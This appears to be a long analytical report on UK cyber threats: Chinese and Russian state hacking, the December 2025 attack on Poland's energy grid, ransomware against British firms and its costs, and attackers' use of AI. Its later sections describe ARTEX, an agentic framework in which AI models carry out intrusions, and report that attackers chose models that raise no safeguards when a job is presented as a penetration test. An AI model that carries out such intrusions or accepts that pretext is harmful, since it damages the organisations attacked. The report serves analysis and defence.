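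Xiao's argument is mainly about double standards, and there it has some force. The UK doesn't claim to abstain from offensive hacking. In the same announcement that condemned i-Soon and Integrity Tech, the government pointed out that it has its own National Cyber Force and has published principles for how the force operates. Its position is that states may use these capabilities if they do so responsibly. But outsiders have little chance of checking whether secret operations follow the principles, so Beijing has no particular reason to believe that they do. Xiao also accused some British politicians and agencies of backing an American push to let private firms carry out cyber strikes for the state. If Western governments allow this, the UK's complaint about Chinese hackers for hire will be much harder to defend.

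What the NSA does with Mythos has no bearing on whether i-Soon targeted those 80 systems. The December sanctions didn't involve AI, so an argument about who leads in AI weapons is irrelevant to them. That argument also does little to weaken the NCSC's claim about AI, because the NCSC was ranking the states that threaten Britain, and the United States isn't one of them. If anything, the NSA report makes the NCSC's judgement about China's intent more believable, because a country that expects AI attacks from a rival has an obvious motive to develop its own. Xiao comes close to saying so when he defends the right of threatened countries to build a deterrent.

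To answer the allegations, Beijing or the companies would have to address specifics, such as who ran the network of 260,000 hijacked devices and what it was for. The UK could likewise strengthen its case by publishing the dates and victims of the attacks it blames on i-Soon.

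## Russia: the attack on Poland's energy grid and other attributed operations

On 29 December 2025 hackers struck wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturer in Poland. The UK and the EU later blamed the FSB, Russia's security service. Polish investigators have published details that the UK left out of its Chinese cases, including dates, targets and damage. Their evidence fits the accusation against the FSB fairly well, but it contains only one sign of AI and doesn't support the British claim that 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

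### Audacity and the threshold of armed conflict

The NCSC calls Russia "audacious", which describes a willingness to take risks, whereas it calls China "sophisticated", which describes skill. According to ABC News, Horne said at the launch that Russia intentionally conducts cyber campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict. Such campaigns do harm, but not enough for the victim to call them an armed attack and respond with force. Nobody has defined the threshold exactly, which helps the attacker because allies can disagree about whether a given attack has crossed it.

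In April 2026, Horne warned that Russia was using cyber techniques from the war in Ukraine beyond that conflict, according to Holyrood's *Russia moving cyber threats ‘beyond the battlefield’* (2026). An Associated Press story in Newsday reports that authorities in Sweden, Poland, Denmark and Norway had also recently warned of Russia-linked hackers targeting infrastructure such as power plants and dams.

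The attack on Poland's energy grid is the review's case study. It happened during the review year but outside the UK, so it is presumably not among the 80 nationally significant incidents. It shows what hackers were willing to do to a NATO member, but is only indirect evidence about the danger to Britain. However, Computer Weekly's *Russia's cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert* reports that the NCSC warned British utilities after the attack.

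The best support for the word "audacious" comes from Marcin Dudek, head of CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams. According to SecurityWeek, he told the Associated Press that he knew of no other destructive cyber attack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. Earlier incidents in Poland had mostly involved criminals who wanted money, but in this one, he said, "the motivation was just destruction".

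### What the attackers hit and what they broke

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026, covers attacks on a manufacturer, at least 30 wind and solar farms, and a large combined heat and power plant, which generates electricity and heats nearby homes. The attacks came during low temperatures and snowstorms.

At the farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each site to the grid. These usually have no staff, and grid operators monitor and control them remotely. Every site had a remote-access gateway that was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Much of the equipment behind it still had its factory-set passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted files from others, which cut the grid operators off from the farms. The farms kept generating electricity. The security company Dragos found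 that some control equipment was permanently damaged, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*.

At the large plant, CERT Polska found suspicious activity going back to March 2025, but couldn't confirm that the same attackers were behind the activity that spring and late in the year. The attackers stole sensitive information and were particularly interested in industrial control systems. On 29 December they tried to spread a wiper, a program that permanently destroys data. Security software detected the wiper altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers modified the wiper and tried again the same day, but failed.

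The attackers did more at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Poland's prime minister said in January that they had hit two plants (The Hacker News, 2026), but CERT Polska did not publish a technical account of the second until 8 August, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers reached the smaller plant from a hacked wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with equipment at both sites. A configuration mistake allowed any device on that network to contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real-world attack that used this route.

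After exploring the plant's network for about a week, the attackers stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. That shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Starting at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, staff reset the controllers and restored them from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

Maintenance was under way at the smaller plant on the day of the attack, so staff assumed that the contractor's engineers had caused the shutdown by mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. If the smaller plant had been the only target, the incident might have been recorded as a maintenance error, which is another reason to treat official counts of sabotage as minimums.

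The UK government says the attack failed. That is true of its effect on customers, but the attackers stopped a turbine, ruined control equipment and cut operators off from about 30 sites. They seem to have been only moderately skilled. The route through the mobile network was new and took some persistence, but much of the damage depended on passwords that nobody had changed.

### Heat or electricity for 500,000 people

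The best-known figure about the attack comes from *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, which the UK government published when it named the FSB. It says the attack could have caused 500,000 citizens "to lose electricity in the depths of winter". The NCSC repeated the figure in the review, and Constantin gives it as the number of people who could have lost "power". *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) describes a foiled plot to cut power to 500,000 people, which treats the blackout as the attackers' aim.

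CERT Polska gives nearly the same number, but for heat, saying that the large plant supplies almost half a million customers. It does not estimate how many people could have lost electricity, but it says that even if the attackers had stopped all 30 wind and solar farms, the loss would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system at that time.

ThaiCERT was more worried about the grid. Its *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 5% of Poland's output, and warns that such attacks can severely destabilise a grid's frequency. That is a reasonable concern about attacks of this type, but CERT Polska's judgement about what would have happened in Poland that day deserves more weight because it refers to the actual conditions.

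The British figure most likely counts heat customers as electricity customers, perhaps because of the word "power", though the UK may have a separate estimate that it hasn't published. The large plant does generate electricity, but other power stations on a national grid can usually make up for the loss of one plant, while homes on a local heating network have few alternatives. The EU's statement of the same day, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, accuses Russia of sabotaging Polish heat and power plants but gives no figure for the people at risk.

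The half-million figure for heat is also a worst case. According to Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper*, the wiper targeted computers that would have helped with recovery from an outage, and would not have wiped the systems that control the grid. CERT Polska does not say that a successful wipe would have stopped the heating. At the smaller plant, the attackers did reach the controllers, but the homes there stayed warm.

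The estimate also affects how well the attack fits Horne's description. If half a million people had lost their heating in a snowstorm, some could have died, and Poland's allies would have found it hard to treat the attack as below the threshold of armed conflict. Either the attackers were willing to risk crossing that threshold or they expected to do much less damage than the British estimate.

### FSB or GRU

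Investigators agreed that the attackers were Russian or linked to Russia, but disagreed about which agency they worked for. CERT Polska's evidence pointed to the FSB, while two security companies pointed to hackers usually associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

CERT Polska traced the hacked servers and routers through which the attackers had connected. These largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had described, used by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and others call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. An August 2025 FBI report tied that group to the FSB's Centre 16, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. CERT Polska cautioned that nobody had publicly linked the group to a destructive attack before.

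The Slovak company ESET started from the wiper, which it named DynoWiper. In January, ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm, a hacking group commonly identified with the GRU's Unit 74455, with medium confidence. In a later analysis ESET explained its reasons:

- DynoWiper works much like a wiper from a November 2025 attack on a Ukrainian financial institution, which ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence.
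- The attackers spread it through the victim's own system for managing its computers, as Sandworm often does.
- Sandworm has a long record of attacking energy companies, including in Poland.
- ESET knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers against targets in the EU.

The fourth reason is the weakest, because it would count against any group attacking in this way for the first time. ESET also gave a reason for doubt, noting that Sandworm had usually worked covertly in Poland, either spying or disguising destructive attacks as ransomware.

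Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group called ELECTRUM, based on the company's work for one of the affected parties. A companion report, Dragos' *ELECTRUM*, identifies the group as the one behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid. ESET attributes those earlier attacks to Sandworm, so the two names probably refer to the same hackers.

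CERT Polska said it couldn't determine whether Sandworm had taken part in the attack because the resemblances were too general. DynoWiper had a similar overall design to older Sandworm wipers, and the script that spread it used a familiar technique but shared no code with earlier ones.

Both attributions could be right. In its later analysis, ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm and says another group may have broken in first and then handed over to Sandworm. ESET had confirmed such handovers in Ukraine in 2025. But CERT Polska's findings make a complete handover in Poland less likely, because the infrastructure it linked to Static Tundra was in use from the first break-in through to the deployment of the wiper. If Sandworm took over, it used the other group's connections. Sandworm may instead have supplied the wiper and done nothing else.

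On 13 July 2026, more than six months after the attack, the UK and the EU attributed it to the FSB's Centre 16. According to Holyrood, the UK's other names for this unit include Static Tundra and Berserk Bear, so the attribution agrees with CERT Polska's. The UK and the EU may have had secret intelligence that settles the matter, but the British announcement presents no evidence. It is also unclear how independent their conclusion is, since Poland is an EU member and CERT Polska's findings had been public since January. The attribution makes the FSB the most likely to have run the operation, but it doesn't rule out help from the GRU.

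Moscow's general denials do not explain why the attackers used a network that the FBI had already tied to the FSB. Russia could argue that someone else could have used the network, since it consisted of hacked servers and routers belonging to other people. But that person would also have needed a motive for attacking Polish heat and power plants without asking for money.

### Sanctions and other warnings

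In its 13 July announcement, the UK also sanctioned 24 people and organisations, including three senior GRU officers whom it accuses of directing cyber and "hybrid" operations (hostile acts short of open war). The government says that the cyber division of GRU Unit 29155 worked with criminals and a company called IMPULS to recruit hackers from Russian universities. Ten of the 24 were people behind Rybar, a media company that the UK says is resourced by the Russian state and spreads false stories about Ukraine. The allegations against Rybar concern propaganda and election interference rather than hacking.

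The government also said that Russia had used passwords stolen with Lumma Stealer, a criminal tool, to spy on targets around the world. It cited a National Crime Agency figure of at least 2,100 Lumma Stealer victims in the UK in six months. That figure measures how widely criminals used the tool, not how many of the victims interested Russian intelligence, which may have picked out a handful of useful passwords.

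Separately, Computer Weekly reported that the UK and 12 other countries had urged businesses to secure their routers because Russian-backed hackers were using vulnerable ones to attack critical infrastructure. Over the previous three years, the NCSC had also exposed several parts of Centre 16, including the group Turla, and their methods, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues warning over Russian intelligence-backed threat group*.

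Much of what governments say about Centre 16 outside Poland concerns spying. The EU accuses it of espionage against French government bodies since 2010 and against France's defence industry in 2025, and of targeting government entities in Germany. If the attribution is right, the Polish attack was a considerable escalation for a unit better known in public for stealing information. It would also mean that Russia may later use access gained for spying to carry out sabotage. At the large Polish plant, the intruders stole data for some time before they tried to destroy anything.

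### How far Russia directs hacktivists

Hacktivists are hackers who say they act for a political cause. Pro-Russian hacktivists often use denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or online service with so much traffic that users can't reach it. Thomas Murray's *Persistent Pro-Russian Hacktivist DDoS Campaigns Target UK Public and Critical Services* describes repeated campaigns of this kind against British services. These attacks are a nuisance and can interrupt services that people need, but they are far less serious than an attack that stops a turbine.

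Governments suspect that some of these groups are less independent than they claim. The EU calls them "self-proclaimed hacktivists" and says that some of the hacktivists, criminals and private companies linked to Russia act under Russian "instructions, direction or control". That wording closely follows the test in international law for when a state is responsible for what private people do. A group that attacks a target on a Russian officer's orders would meet the test, but one that picks British targets because it supports the war in Ukraine would not, even if Russian officials were pleased with the result.

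The EU statement doesn't say which hacktivist groups meet the test or how many do. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) goes further in one way by saying that Russia "relies on" hacktivist groups alongside its intelligence services, criminals and private companies. But a state can rely on volunteers without giving them orders. The British announcement of the same day mentions criminal proxies but not hacktivists.

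Russia benefits from this uncertainty. It loses little by letting sympathisers harass other countries, and its own officers can hide by posing as volunteers. "Pro-Russian" therefore describes a group's sympathies, and a pro-Russian attack on a British website counts as a Russian state operation only if there is evidence that the state directed it.

### One script that a language model probably wrote

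CERT Polska found one likely use of AI in the Polish attacks. The wiper used against the manufacturer, which CERT Polska named LazyWiper, was separate from DynoWiper. The part that overwrote files didn't match the style of the rest of the script and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably generated that part, and likely most of the script.

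The resulting code was poor. It overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but so clumsily that it took longer than overwriting the whole file would have. Russian hackers had already been writing wipers for years without AI. According to CERT Polska, the manufacturer was an opportunistic target with no connection to the energy companies, so this code played no part in the attack on the energy sites.

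CERT Polska couldn't use the AI-written script for attribution because it had no distinctive features. Attributing malware by comparing code depends on programmers having recognizable habits, and ESET's case for Sandworm rests partly on such a comparison. If more attackers use AI models to write their code, investigators will have to rely more on other evidence, such as the servers and routers that led CERT Polska to the FSB.

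Neither CERT Polska nor ESET reports any sign of AI in DynoWiper. The malware even leaves out a space in the name of a standard Windows folder, which CERT Polska attributed to a mistake by the attacker. CERT Polska describes some of the destruction at the energy sites as automated, but a simple script can damage a list of devices one by one. CERT Polska's account of the smaller plant doesn't suggest AI either.

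Britain and the EU also did not mention AI in their accusations of 13 July. The NCSC said in its 2025 review that hackers linked to Russia use language models, and investigators have found Russian malware that queries a language model while it runs. But the sabotage that governments have publicly blamed on Russia in this period was conventional, apart from one badly written script at a manufacturer.

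The Polish case does fit Horne's argument that AI makes old flaws easier to find and exploit. CERT Polska found that the mistake in the private mobile network was common in Poland, and believes similar networks abroad have it too. An AI system that could find such networks quickly would let attackers target more plants.

Russia does not need such a system to attack energy infrastructure. The attackers in Poland stopped a turbine with stolen access and a factory-set password. RUSI's *Testing Europe's Resolve*, published in September 2026, describes cyber attacks on energy infrastructure as the most credible Russian threat to Europe this winter.

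## Criminal groups and the damage they did

Criminal hackers mostly want money, whereas the hackers who attacked Poland's power plants wanted to destroy things. Criminals damage a company's systems because a company that can't operate is more likely to pay. In 2025 they disrupted several of Britain's best-known businesses, and one attack was large enough to affect the national growth figures.

### How a ransomware operation makes money

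A single ransomware attack often involves several independent businesses. Suppose a clerk at a building supplier types a password into a fake login page. The thief who collects it may sell the access on a criminal forum, along with a note of the company's revenue, instead of attacking the company himself. Security researchers call such sellers initial access brokers.

The buyer, known as an affiliate, carries out the attack by exploring the network, copying sensitive files and then locking the originals, usually with ransomware rented from a separate group of developers. The developers also tend to run the website where stolen files appear if a victim refuses to pay. In return they take a cut of each ransom, often a fifth or more.

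Affiliates may then negotiate the ransom themselves or leave it to a negotiator who works with the developers. Victims may also hire a specialist negotiator. Other criminals launder the money.

*6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025), a blog post by the security vendor CyberSmart, describes a black market where people can buy ready-made ransomware without really knowing how it works. This slightly overstates how little they need to know, since buyers still have to find their way around an unfamiliar network. But they don't need to write software or break in, the tasks that once kept most criminals out.

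The market also explains why criminals choose most victims by opportunity. Brokers sell whatever access they have, and affiliates choose from what is on offer, taking into account who can pay. According to CPO Magazine, the NCSC's 2025 review described most attackers as "sector agnostic". Criminals who find a company well defended can buy access to another, unlike a spy who wants a particular ministry's files and will keep trying to get them.

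These groups are hard to stop because they divide the work. If police arrest the developers, the affiliates can rent ransomware from someone else, and the brokers can still sell access. The law firm Alston & Bird, summarising the NCSC's view, said ransomware remained prevalent despite police efforts to disrupt it.

*The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos of organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, gives some idea of how attackers get in. In the 12 months before the survey, compromised credentials were the most common cause, at 28% of attacks, followed by malicious email at 25% and phishing at 22%. Software flaws accounted for 18%, down from 36%.

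The fall to 18% suggests that criminals were not yet using AI to exploit software flaws on a large scale by mid-2026, because that should have pushed the share up. This evidence is inconclusive because victims don't always know how an attacker got in, and the number of attacks through software flaws could have risen while their share fell.

### What the NCSC says about ransomware

In December 2024 the NCSC called ransomware the most pervasive cyber threat to UK organisations, citing the attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the health service, as its example. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), a ransomware attack on a key health service supplier in 2024 disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and thousands of procedures.

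The 2025 review gave stronger evidence for ranking ransomware so high. DIGIT reported that most of that year's 18 highly significant incidents were ransomware attacks. According to CPO Magazine, the NCSC traced the most severe incidents to a very small set of attackers. If so, a few successful police operations could noticeably reduce the worst harm, at least for a while, though the wider market would survive.

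Criminals are less prominent in coverage of the 2026 review. They appear mainly in the forecast that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure. ABC News mentions only one attack on a British company, the one on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR).

In its 2024 review, the NCSC (2024) had already warned that criminals were adapting their business models to AI and using it to increase the volume and impact of attacks. AI companies have since documented extortion carried out with their own models, but none of the well-known British cases below has been shown to be an example of this.

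### Marks & Spencer and Co-op

In spring 2025 hackers attacked two large British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. M&S stopped taking online orders for about six weeks, and Co-op shops ran short of some goods. *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the M&S attack as ransomware and puts its expected cost at more than £300 million.

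Insurance Business' *UK faces four major cyberattacks weekly* gives losses of £300 million for M&S and £206 million for the Co-op, but the two figures measure different things. M&S estimated its lost profit before insurance payouts and savings. The Co-op's figure was for lost sales, and the company put the effect on its profit at about £80 million. Lost sales can be larger than lost profit because a shop may save some of the cost of goods it doesn't sell.

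Both attacks came before the period of the 2026 review. They belong to the year in which the NCSC recorded 204 nationally significant incidents.

### The Jaguar Land Rover attack

JLR detected the attack on 31 August 2025 and shut down its computer systems to contain it. Its British factories stopped making cars on 1 September and began a phased restart on 8 October.

A shutdown at JLR quickly affects its suppliers because carmakers keep few parts in stock and rely on frequent deliveries. When the production lines stopped, many orders for parts stopped too. A small company that made seats or brackets mainly for JLR could lose most of its income even though hackers had not attacked its own computers. The British government said in September 2025 that JLR's supply chain employed around 120,000 people.

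The government responded with a £1.5 billion loan guarantee, according to RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*. A guarantee costs taxpayers money only if the borrower fails to repay, so the £1.5 billion is not in itself a cost of the attack.

JLR reported direct costs of about £196 million, as Constantin notes. That covers what the company spent because of the attack, but not the profit it lost on cars it never built or the losses of its suppliers and dealers. In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that estimates the cost of major cyber events, tried to include these losses and put the total at about £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 UK organisations. This is a modelled estimate and could be well off, but one would expect the wider loss to be several times the direct cost when a manufacturer of JLR's size stops production for five weeks.

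#### The effect on growth

In its 2026 review, the NCSC says the attack contributed to UK growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*, the government told Parliament that the attack had reduced September's GDP by 0.17%. September is one of the quarter's three months, so the effect on the whole quarter was about 0.06%. Without the attack, the published growth figure would have been 0.1% or 0.2%, depending on rounding.

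The phrase "contributed to" is therefore fair. It is remarkable that an attack on one company shows up in national statistics, but the quarter would have been weak without it.

The attack was still affecting car industry figures a year later. Xinhua's *Britain's automotive production up 4.8 pct in October* (2026) reports that British car output in October 2026 was 6.2% higher than a year before. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which compiled the data, said a major cyber incident had made October 2025 exceptionally weak. Output of cars and commercial vehicles over the first ten months of 2026 was 2.3% lower than in the same period of 2025, which included the JLR shutdown, so the industry evidently had larger problems than cyber attacks.

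#### Who did it

In September 2025, a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility for the attack and posted screenshots that appeared to come from inside JLR's network. The name combines those of three known hacking groups: Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. The screenshots are stronger evidence than a claim alone, but they show only that the group had seen inside the network or knew someone who had. Criminals also gain a reputation from attacking well-known victims, so they have a reason to exaggerate their role.

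In a radio interview on 14 October 2025, a RUSI commentator said the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and JLR were "definitely not" directed or tasked by the Russian state (RUSI, *Times Radio with John Pienaar*, 2025). That seems likely, given how closely the attacks resemble ordinary extortion, though six weeks after JLR stopped production was early to be so certain.

There seems to be no published evidence that the JLR attackers used AI. Constantin and ABC News both discuss the attack in articles about AI threats, but neither suggests that AI was involved. The attackers may still have used it, since most uses of AI leave no trace on the victim's systems.

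The JLR attack is also an awkward example for the 2026 review because it came to light on the last day of the previous review year but did almost all its harm in the new one. The NCSC could reasonably have counted it in either year's total.

### The £14.7 billion estimate

The NCSC also cites government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year, or about 0.5% of GDP. The consultancy KPMG produced the estimate with help from academics at University College London and explains it in *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025). The estimate is not a total of companies' actual losses, because hardly any British companies publish them.

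KPMG instead multiplied an average cost by an estimated number of attacks:

1. It took average costs from a 2022 study by the research company Cyentia, which relies mostly on American incidents. After converting these to pounds and adjusting them for company size, industry and inflation, KPMG arrived at an average of £194,729 per attack.
2. It used a British government survey to estimate the share of businesses that suffer a "significant" attack in a year. An attack counts if it had a harmful result, such as stolen data or lost access to files, and cost at least £500.
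3. It applied those shares to official counts of British businesses.

Dividing the total by the average gives about 75,000 attacks a year. KPMG uses "significant" independently of the NCSC's grades, and the term covers an attack that costs a hairdresser £600, which the NCSC would probably never hear about.

#### Why the total could be too high

The American average may not suit the British attacks KPMG applied it to. Cyentia's incidents were presumably serious enough for someone to record them publicly, while the British survey includes attacks that cost as little as £500. KPMG acknowledges that its averages are substantially higher than the costs businesses report in the survey, although it doubts that those businesses measure their costs accurately.

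The problem is clearest for the smallest companies. KPMG estimates that an attack costs a "micro" business £152,766 on average, and it defines such a business as one with a turnover of up to £650,000. The average attack would therefore cost at least 23% of a year's turnover. Some attacks surely cost that much, but it is hard to believe that the average attack costing more than £500 does. Most British businesses are very small, so an error here would have a large effect on the total.

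Cyentia's data also include costs from accidental disclosure, such as leaving a database open to the internet, and from system failures. Together these make up 7% of the costs, so "malicious cyber activity" does not quite describe them all.

#### Why it could be too low

KPMG used the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* costs) rather than the ordinary average. This reduces the influence of very expensive attacks, so it is a sensible way to describe a typical attack but a bad way to estimate a total.

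If nine attacks cost £10,000 each and a tenth costs £10 million, the total is £10.09 million. The geometric mean is about £20,000, which multiplied by ten gives only about £200,000. The method misses nearly all of the cost because nearly all of it came from one attack. Real losses are uneven in much the same way, as the JLR attack showed.

The survey covers only a sample of businesses, so it will probably miss the few that suffer extreme losses. It also excludes the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and JLR, which happened after KPMG finished its research in March 2025.

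It is hard to say whether the errors that raise the estimate outweigh those that lower it. Other sources don't narrow the range much. KPMG puts the average cost of a ransomware attack at £210,128, but mentions two studies with medians of £17,000 and almost £500,000. Sophos' 2026 survey gives an average recovery cost of $1.49 million (about £1.1 million) for mid-sized and larger organisations.

KPMG calls its results "indicative only", and DSIT in effect does the same. People who quote the figure tend to leave out this caution, though RUSI's article on cyber strategy at least calls it an estimate.

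The figure is good enough to show that cyber attacks cost British business billions rather than millions. Because it covers a single year, it can't show whether the cost is rising. It also doesn't separate attacks by criminals from attacks by states, or show how much of the cost AI caused.

### Whether crime or states matter more

In the same Times Radio interview, the RUSI commentator said that "it's really cybercrime that is having the biggest impact on the UK", rather than China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Horne, however, said in April 2026 that most nationally significant incidents now came from states, and in June that states were probably behind about three-quarters of the infrastructure incidents the NCSC managed.

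These positions conflict less than they seem to. The RUSI commentator was talking about disruption that had already happened, and described the state threat as "ever present", particularly in espionage. Horne was mostly talking about the number of serious incidents and what hostile states might do. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) did not rank states and criminals, and warned that threats from both were escalating rapidly.

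Whether criminals or states attack more often depends on which attacks one counts. DSIT reports that 43% of UK businesses, more than 600,000, experienced a breach or attack in a year. Foreign intelligence services have no interest in most of those businesses, so criminals must be responsible for the great majority. But states account for more of the attacks on the networks that the NCSC watches most closely.

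Most of the highly significant incidents in 2024–25 were criminal ransomware attacks. The Synnovis attack showed that criminals can harm patients even when they only want money. No state is publicly known to have disrupted British life in this period on the scale of the attacks on JLR or Synnovis. The Russian attack on Poland shows that a state might try, although Polish customers kept their heat and electricity.

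**Financial loss** also makes crime look like the greater threat, partly because the cost of espionage is harder to see. A company whose designs a foreign state has copied may blame a lost contract on a cheaper competitor. According to DSIT, the consultancy Alma Economics estimated for the government that attacks aimed at intellectual property cost between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. The upper figure is more than four times the estimated loss from the JLR attack. But not everyone who steals business secrets works for a state, and DSIT warns against adding this estimate to KPMG's.

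Company accounts also leave out some of the harm from crime. Frontier Economics, another consultancy, estimated that data breaches in 2023 led to fraud against 437,000 people, costing around £755 million a year. These losses rarely make the news because they are spread across so many people.

Horne's case is stronger on possible future damage. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, estimated in 2022 that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily increase government borrowing by around £30 billion. KPMG estimated that a week of rail disruption would cost about £1.8 billion, though it rated the likelihood of its scenario as low. A state that has secretly gained access to a power network may be more dangerous than criminal groups, even if it has cost the UK almost nothing so far.

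Criminals could also cause a national emergency, and the NCSC's forecast is about ransomware attacks on infrastructure. A state preparing for war might want such an emergency, but a gang that wants to be paid has some reason to avoid one, since it would bring far more attention from police and intelligence agencies.

The RUSI commentator was therefore probably right about the harm done in 2025, and may also have been right about 2026. The later year is harder to check because neither ABC News nor Martin reports how many of the 80 nationally significant incidents involved ransomware. Without that number, it is unclear whether the NCSC put more emphasis on states because criminals did less damage or because it is more worried about what states will do next.

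## What AI companies and investigators have seen attackers do with AI

The clearest evidence that attackers use AI comes from autumn 2026, just after the review year ended, when hackers took up ARTEX, a free tool that lets AI carry out most of an intrusion. Investigators have linked ARTEX to a Chinese group and to thefts by criminals. The known Russian uses of AI are more modest. The criminals who stopped production at JLR and emptied shelves at the Co-op are not known to have used AI. Using AI to spread propaganda is a separate problem, because the aim is to change people's minds rather than break into computers.

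### What the NCSC says attackers already do

The NCSC usually describes present use of AI without naming an attacker. In a 2025 assessment that looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly "continue to make" parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, which implied that it already did. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* lists the uses in that assessment:

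- looking for software flaws
- researching victims
- developing malware
- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access

According to ITPro, the NCSC thought attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to support existing tactics. On the probability yardstick, that means at least 95%, but the claim would be true even if only a few gangs were using chatbots to improve their phishing emails.

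The NCSC's 2025 review was more specific about the attackers, attributing a similar list of uses, plus sorting through stolen data, to hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2026 review says AI is "already beginning to reshape" the threat, but this again refers to attackers in general. The statements about China and Russia that Constantin and ABC News quote from it are forecasts or judgements of capability and intent, such as the judgement that China is the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

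The UK's closest intelligence partners have made similar general statements. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned businesses about advanced AI models. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that AI had already been observed making intrusions more efficient and helping attackers identify weaknesses. "Observed" is stronger than "assessed" because it implies somebody saw it happen.

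The NCSC gave its most concrete account three weeks after the review, in a blog post on 24 November. The post reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents in which attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks". One of the post's three authors handles incidents for the NCSC, so it presumably draws on real cases. As Martin describes it, the post doesn't give the size of the rise or the number of attackers who worked for states.

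### How ARTEX works

The NCSC says the framework getting the most attention is ARTEX, a tool for penetration testing. In these tests, security staff attack their own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. ARTEX's developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, said it was meant for authorised tests.

ARTEX relies on AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. Suppose a hacker tells ARTEX to break into a particular insurance company. Some agents look for the company's websites and servers, and others test them. If an attempt fails, the agents adjust it and try again. If they find a password, they check what it opens. The hacker can run the same process against many companies at once.

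The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, describes a tool that needs little human involvement after someone has set the objective. It is particularly good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main website, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has switched off. (The alert refers to "super intelligence agents", but this is only the label that US agencies now use for AI.)

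ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, which can be an American model such as Claude or GPT. Investigators found that Chinese models, above all the DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies they examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the job as a penetration test. These reasons would apply to an attacker in any country, so the choice of model is very weak evidence of an attacker's nationality.

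The FBI and the NCSC emphasise different effects of the tool. The FBI warns that it lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex intrusions against several targets at once. The NCSC thinks that such tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. But it also says they provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Both descriptions can be right, because a skilled hacker could always have checked 500 forgotten web pages for a mistake but would rarely have thought it worth the time.

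ARTEX is now very hard to withdraw. It appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI, and its developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remain available. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), summarising an article in The Hacker News, reports 8,427 panels in data collected between June and 24 November, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer removed the original. Some panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so neither figure is a count of attackers.

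### China: Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

The most detailed case involving a state began with a supplier, ConnectWise, which makes software for companies that manage other firms' computers. Its cloud backup application had access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts so that it could copy their data. In October 2026 attackers took over the application's identity and used it to try to get into the customers' systems.

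Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blames the campaign on a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and regards as aligned with the Chinese state. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group has stolen data since 2021, usually by trying common passwords across many accounts or exploiting internet-facing applications. By September 2026 it was using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations worldwide, in sectors including energy, defence, government and finance.

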